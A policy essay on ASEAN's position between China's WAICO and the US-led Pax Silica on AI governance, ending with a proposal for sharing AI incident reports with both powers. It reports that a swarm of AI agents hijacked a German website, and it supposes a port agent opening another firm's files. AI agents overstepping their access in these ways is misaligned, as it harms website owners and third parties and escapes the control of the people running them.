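China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its short list of principles includes equal rights for all countries to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty, risk-based testing, and human control. In July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao, described the initiative as "sovereignty-focused" and as part of a strong foundation for closer coordination between ASEAN and China on standards and safety norms. The emphasis on sovereignty fits ASEAN's rule of non-interference, and it also suits governments that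 do not want outside scrutiny of how their police use AI.

In July 2025 China proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Five were Southeast Asian: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*).

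WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO covers civilian AI, according to an Indonesian government statement summarised in MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026).

WAICO's Southeast Asian members seem to have joined mainly for technology and investment. Vientiane Times' *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body* reports that the Lao foreign ministry expects membership to bring investment and technology transfer. Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, also stressed technology transfer. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years and AI cooperation centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. If it divided the places equally among the 37 other founding members,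 each would get about 27 a year. That could greatly help a small ministry in Vientiane, but would make little difference in Indonesia.

WAICO is not yet fully operational. China's legislature approved the agreement in November, making China the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The other members have yet to approve it. It is too early to judge whether WAICO will do serious work on safety.

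The China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center is further along, having opened in Beijing on 24 May 2026 with the support of China's industry ministry. It will train ASEAN officials, company staff and students, and display products for farming, health care and transport. In *Opening Remarks* (2026), ASEAN Secretary-General Kao urged ASEAN and China to "move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on using AI widely.

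Kao also offered the help of ASEAN AI SAFE, a safety network ASEAN had not yet established. The network could work with the centre on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test products before the full rules apply. He explained that this would help companies check that their models comply, and would support a governance framework based on a consensus between ASEAN and China. Sandboxes can expose faults before products reach the public. But some of the network's first work would be on products that a Chinese industrial centre wants to promote, and its staff would need to be free to fail them.

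In Manila on 16 November, Malaysia asked for more cooperation with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star. Malaysia will host AI SAFE's office, so it could turn that request into a programme. A useful first project would be joint tests of Chinese open models in Malay, Khmer and Burmese, with all results published, including unfavourable ones.

### American statements and supply-chain declarations

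The US offer to ASEAN on AI changed with the presidency. In October 2024, when Joe Biden was president, ASEAN and US leaders adopted a statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. At the next summit, which Donald Trump attended in October 2025, ASEAN (2025) said that statement had highlighted a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential of AI". The two sides' digital priorities for 2025 included cybersecurity and online scams, but ministers adopted them three days before Biden left office.

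The Trump administration's main offer is Pax Silica, a group of states that want to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. The US State Department launched it in December 2025. Rillera's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains* lists Singapore among the governments that gathered in Washington to sign the first declaration. The Philippines joined later.

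The Pax Silica declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens with prosperity, economic security and the adoption of "trusted technology". Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, was blunter about the purpose in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, arguing that the United States must win the AI race and "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

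Pax Silica had about two dozen members by June 2026. Alongside its second summit that month, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still rates it highly among groups of its kind.

Membership has created political opposition at home for the Philippine government. Tens of thousands of people have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). Residents are more likely to protest against a foreign-backed project that needs that much land than against a declaration on AI norms.

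On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among the signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The signatories agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared task, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). They will set up five working groups and have imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

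Protecting advanced technology from theft has some safety value, since a stolen frontier model could end up with a criminal gang. But the reported terms would not require developers to test their models or tell Southeast Asian governments about failures.

### Australia's digital package

Australia made its own offer in Manila the next day, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a digital package with ASEAN to reduce barriers to digital trade, develop AI safety standards and train workers. He gave few details of how Australia would fund it or carry it out, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

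The package could become more valuable in 2027. Early that year, the Australian government plans to introduce a bill that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development. If parliament passes it, evaluators may learn things about frontier models that no ASEAN regulator can find out alone. Indonesia or Vietnam could ask Australia to share the results, or to let their specialists join an evaluation and test the model in Indonesian or Vietnamese.

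Australia also agreed to set up regular ministerial meetings with ASEAN on transnational crime, including scam centres. Its offer is therefore closer than China's or the United States' to what the region's governments have asked for. However, the offer is not neutral, because Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration the same weekend.

### Seven members in two groups

*ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026) describes Southeast Asia as caught between Pax Silica and WAICO. The two groups' membership lists show that the region's governments have responded differently.

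| States | WAICO (July 2026) | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Founding signatories | – | – |
| Singapore | – | Member | Signed |
| Philippines | – | Member | – |
| Brunei, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | – | – | – |

Nine more countries became founding members of WAICO between July and November, and some of them may be Southeast Asian.

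The four states in the last row look non-aligned, but Timor-Leste may have had nobody to assess the offers. A state can also join one group and still hedge. Malaysia belongs to WAICO and depends on American chips, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and hosts Chinese AI researchers and companies.

A state can join both WAICO and Pax Silica. Starr lists Kazakhstan as a member of both. Indonesia's coordinating economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, who signed the WAICO agreement, called the two groups "not necessarily at odds" because they have different priorities. He is right for now, because Pax Silica is mostly about who supplies chips and minerals, while WAICO promises training and cooperation. They would conflict if Pax Silica's members had to exclude Chinese technology or WAICO's members had to adopt Chinese standards.

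### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

While they competed for partners, the two powers also began to talk to each other about AI risks. They had tried before, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

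More than two years then passed without an official dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start one. ThePrint reported that the US government by then feared a Chinese developer would build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and that it wanted to raise claims that Chinese companies were copying American models.

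At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The quoted passages do not define an incident or mention other countries. Officials might therefore use the channel for a runaway cyberattack but not for a faulty medical chatbot in Thailand.

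Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. It was their third meeting of the year, and disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on basic safeguards, but it is unclear what these cover beyond military AI.

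The military understanding is vague. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, first described it as keeping humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the same interview as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The difference matters in the South China Sea, where China disputes waters with several ASEAN members. If an armed drone decided by itself to fire on one patrol boat, that would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

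The two presidents expected to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Must ASEAN build its own governance?

*A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Phar and Li, 2026), published in The Jakarta Post two weeks after the Washington summit, argued that the hotline would help the superpowers manage crises but would not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage of frontier technology.

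An incident in Germany illustrates why countries outside a US–China channel would also need warnings. In spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, ThePrint reported. If the US–China channel had existed, an American official could have used it to assure Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel would not have included Germany, and the website's owner would still have needed a warning. A hospital in Manila would be in the same position if agents attacked it, because the Philippines would not be part of the channel.

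Southeast Asia does benefit from the hotline in one respect. A war that began with a misread AI cyberattack could easily spread to the region, so making such a war less likely protects people there too.

It is less clear what ASEAN could achieve through its own governance. Its members can decide who receives a warning about an incident and how fast a regulator passes it on, and they can help one another repair systems, but most warnings would still have to come from a foreign developer or its government. ASEAN therefore needs both its own reporting system and a way to receive the information that the United States and China share with each other. Brookings lists expansion to other countries among the unsettled issues in the US–China talks, so ASEAN has an opportunity to ask both governments to warn any country affected by an incident.

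### The case for a mediating role

Some supporters of engagement argue that Southeast Asian governments can help the United States and China agree because they deal with both. ASEAN already meets regularly with each of them. Kao said in Shanghai that ASEAN's partnership with China could help a "broader coalition", and not only the largest powers, shape AI governance.

虎嗅网's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, presents regional blocs as a third path. It argues that blocs move faster than global forums because they have fewer members with more similar views. They can also write AI rules into trade agreements, so that a country that breaks the rules loses trade benefits. The digest gives ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) as an example.

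This argument fits the European Union better than ASEAN, whose members seldom move fast and whose DEFA seems to do little more than commit them to cooperate on AI. But neither superpower can easily supply rules that a country can adopt without appearing to take a side.

Mediating between the United States and China is harder. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without ASEAN's help, and no Southeast Asian government is known to have a part in the official talks.

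ASEAN could more realistically provide a backup channel. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, and the new channel depends heavily on the two presidents getting on well. If it fails, technical officials from both countries could still meet at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore on a narrow subject such as how to classify incidents. ASEAN would have to start the workshops while relations are good, since Beijing and Washington are unlikely to accept a new forum during a dispute.

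### Objections to engaging both

Critics doubt that ASEAN's eleven members can stay on good terms with both powers and still act together. Before Trump's November visit, The Star's *Trump's return puts Asean's balancing act to the test* (2026) reported expectations that ASEAN would choose a side without saying so. The membership lists suggest that the members are choosing separately. Within about a day of each other in November, Singapore signed an American-led declaration on protecting technology and Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to develop safeguards together.

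The split has done ASEAN little harm so far, because Pax Silica's declarations are non-binding and WAICO has barely started. It would do more harm if each group wrote its own rules for reporting incidents. Five ASEAN members might then use a reporting form from Shanghai while Singapore used one from its pilot with European governments. Since ASEAN decides by consensus, it could not easily adopt either. Singapore, a San Francisco signatory, also takes the ASEAN chair in 2027, and WAICO's members may want reassurance that Singapore's proposals are not American ones.

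Another objection is that partners fund what suits them. China's centre promotes the use of AI, partly by displaying products to ASEAN buyers, and Helberg wants American systems to be the default. Australia hopes its neighbours will adopt standards like its own. These aims are reasonable, and a Chinese crop-disease app may help a farmer in Laos. But Southeast Asian governments have asked for prompt incident reports, and people in the region need models that work safely in Khmer and Burmese. The reported terms of these offers guarantee neither. A government that accepts whatever partners propose may end up with several training centres but no one to contact when a model fails.

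ASEAN could set a condition that for every $10 million a partner spends on AI projects in the region, the partner pays $500,000 for independent safety tests in local languages, run by testers whom ASEAN chooses. This 5 per cent would be a very small expense for the partner, but it would fund far more testing than any of the region's poorer states can afford.

The objection about words is the most serious for AI safety. "Secure" and "trusted" can describe a product that works safely, or one from a friendly country. An American chatbot that gives Cambodian farmers the wrong dose of pesticide may be trusted in Pax Silica's sense, while a Chinese model that passed every test might not be. "Safe" can also be taken to mean politically acceptable. The Lao foreign ministry wants to use AI for development while protecting "political, economic and cultural stability", and an official could cite that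 aim to demand a chatbot that refuses to discuss criticism of the government.

Supply chains raise real safety concerns, since a supplier could hide a fault in a chip or a model. A regulator can separate these concerns from politics by asking whether a requirement would still make sense if the supplier came from the other country. Requiring a supplier to let outsiders test a hospital chatbot meets this standard, but banning all models from one country without evidence of a fault does not.

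### One incident report for two governments

Whether a state can work with both powers on safety depends on what happens after an AI incident. For example, a port in Malaysia might use an AI agent, built on an American model, to schedule deliveries. If the agent misread an instruction, opened a Chinese shipping company's files and sent 300 containers to the wrong docks, both governments would have an interest in the incident, the United States because the model is American and China because the affected company is Chinese.

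Malaysia could send both governments a report, but not necessarily the same information at the same time.

| Part of the report | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when, and with which product | Both governments at once | Other ports need it to protect themselves |
| Prompts and logs that reproduce the fault | The developer first, both governments after the repair | Anyone who has them could attack other users |
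| The shipping company's data | Only those who need it to investigate | Privacy law and contracts |
| Who was to blame | Both governments, after an investigation | An early accusation may be wrong |

The first part is easy to share. It contains no trade secrets, and Malaysia could send it through the two embassies on the same day without a treaty or ASEAN's consent. No reported term of WAICO or Pax Silica forbids this.

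The logs are harder to share. If Malaysia sent them to Beijing before the American company had fixed the fault, it could give Chinese intelligence a way into other customers' systems. Sending them only to Washington would favour one side and give American intelligence the same opportunity. Security researchers face a similar problem when they find a flaw in ordinary software. They usually give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair the flaw before they publish it. Malaysia could adopt the same rule for AI and apply it to both American and Chinese developers.

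States need to publish a procedure for handling incidents before one happens, because if officials decide case by case, each choice will look like a favour to somebody. With a published procedure, a Malaysian official who receives an angry call from Washington or Beijing can explain that the other government would have been treated the same way.

Singapore's partners in the San Francisco Declaration want to prevent unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology, and the five working groups might decide that detailed logs from a frontier model count as sensitive. Singapore could ask them now to exempt incident reports, since an exemption would be much harder to obtain after a dispute. A state that gets early access to a restricted model may also have to promise the developer confidentiality, and should make sure the promise allows it to warn others.

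Laos could use the same procedure, but might not notice the incident. It would need someone who can tell an AI failure from an ordinary software fault, and probably help from a neighbouring country to read the logs.

Neither the United States nor China is obliged to reply or to send warnings in return. Malaysia and Singapore, which belong to different groups, could test whether they would by sending both governments the same kind of basic notice for a year and asking for equivalent notices back. If the American or Chinese government objected even to a notice without technical details, other ASEAN members would know to expect pressure over safety as well as chips.
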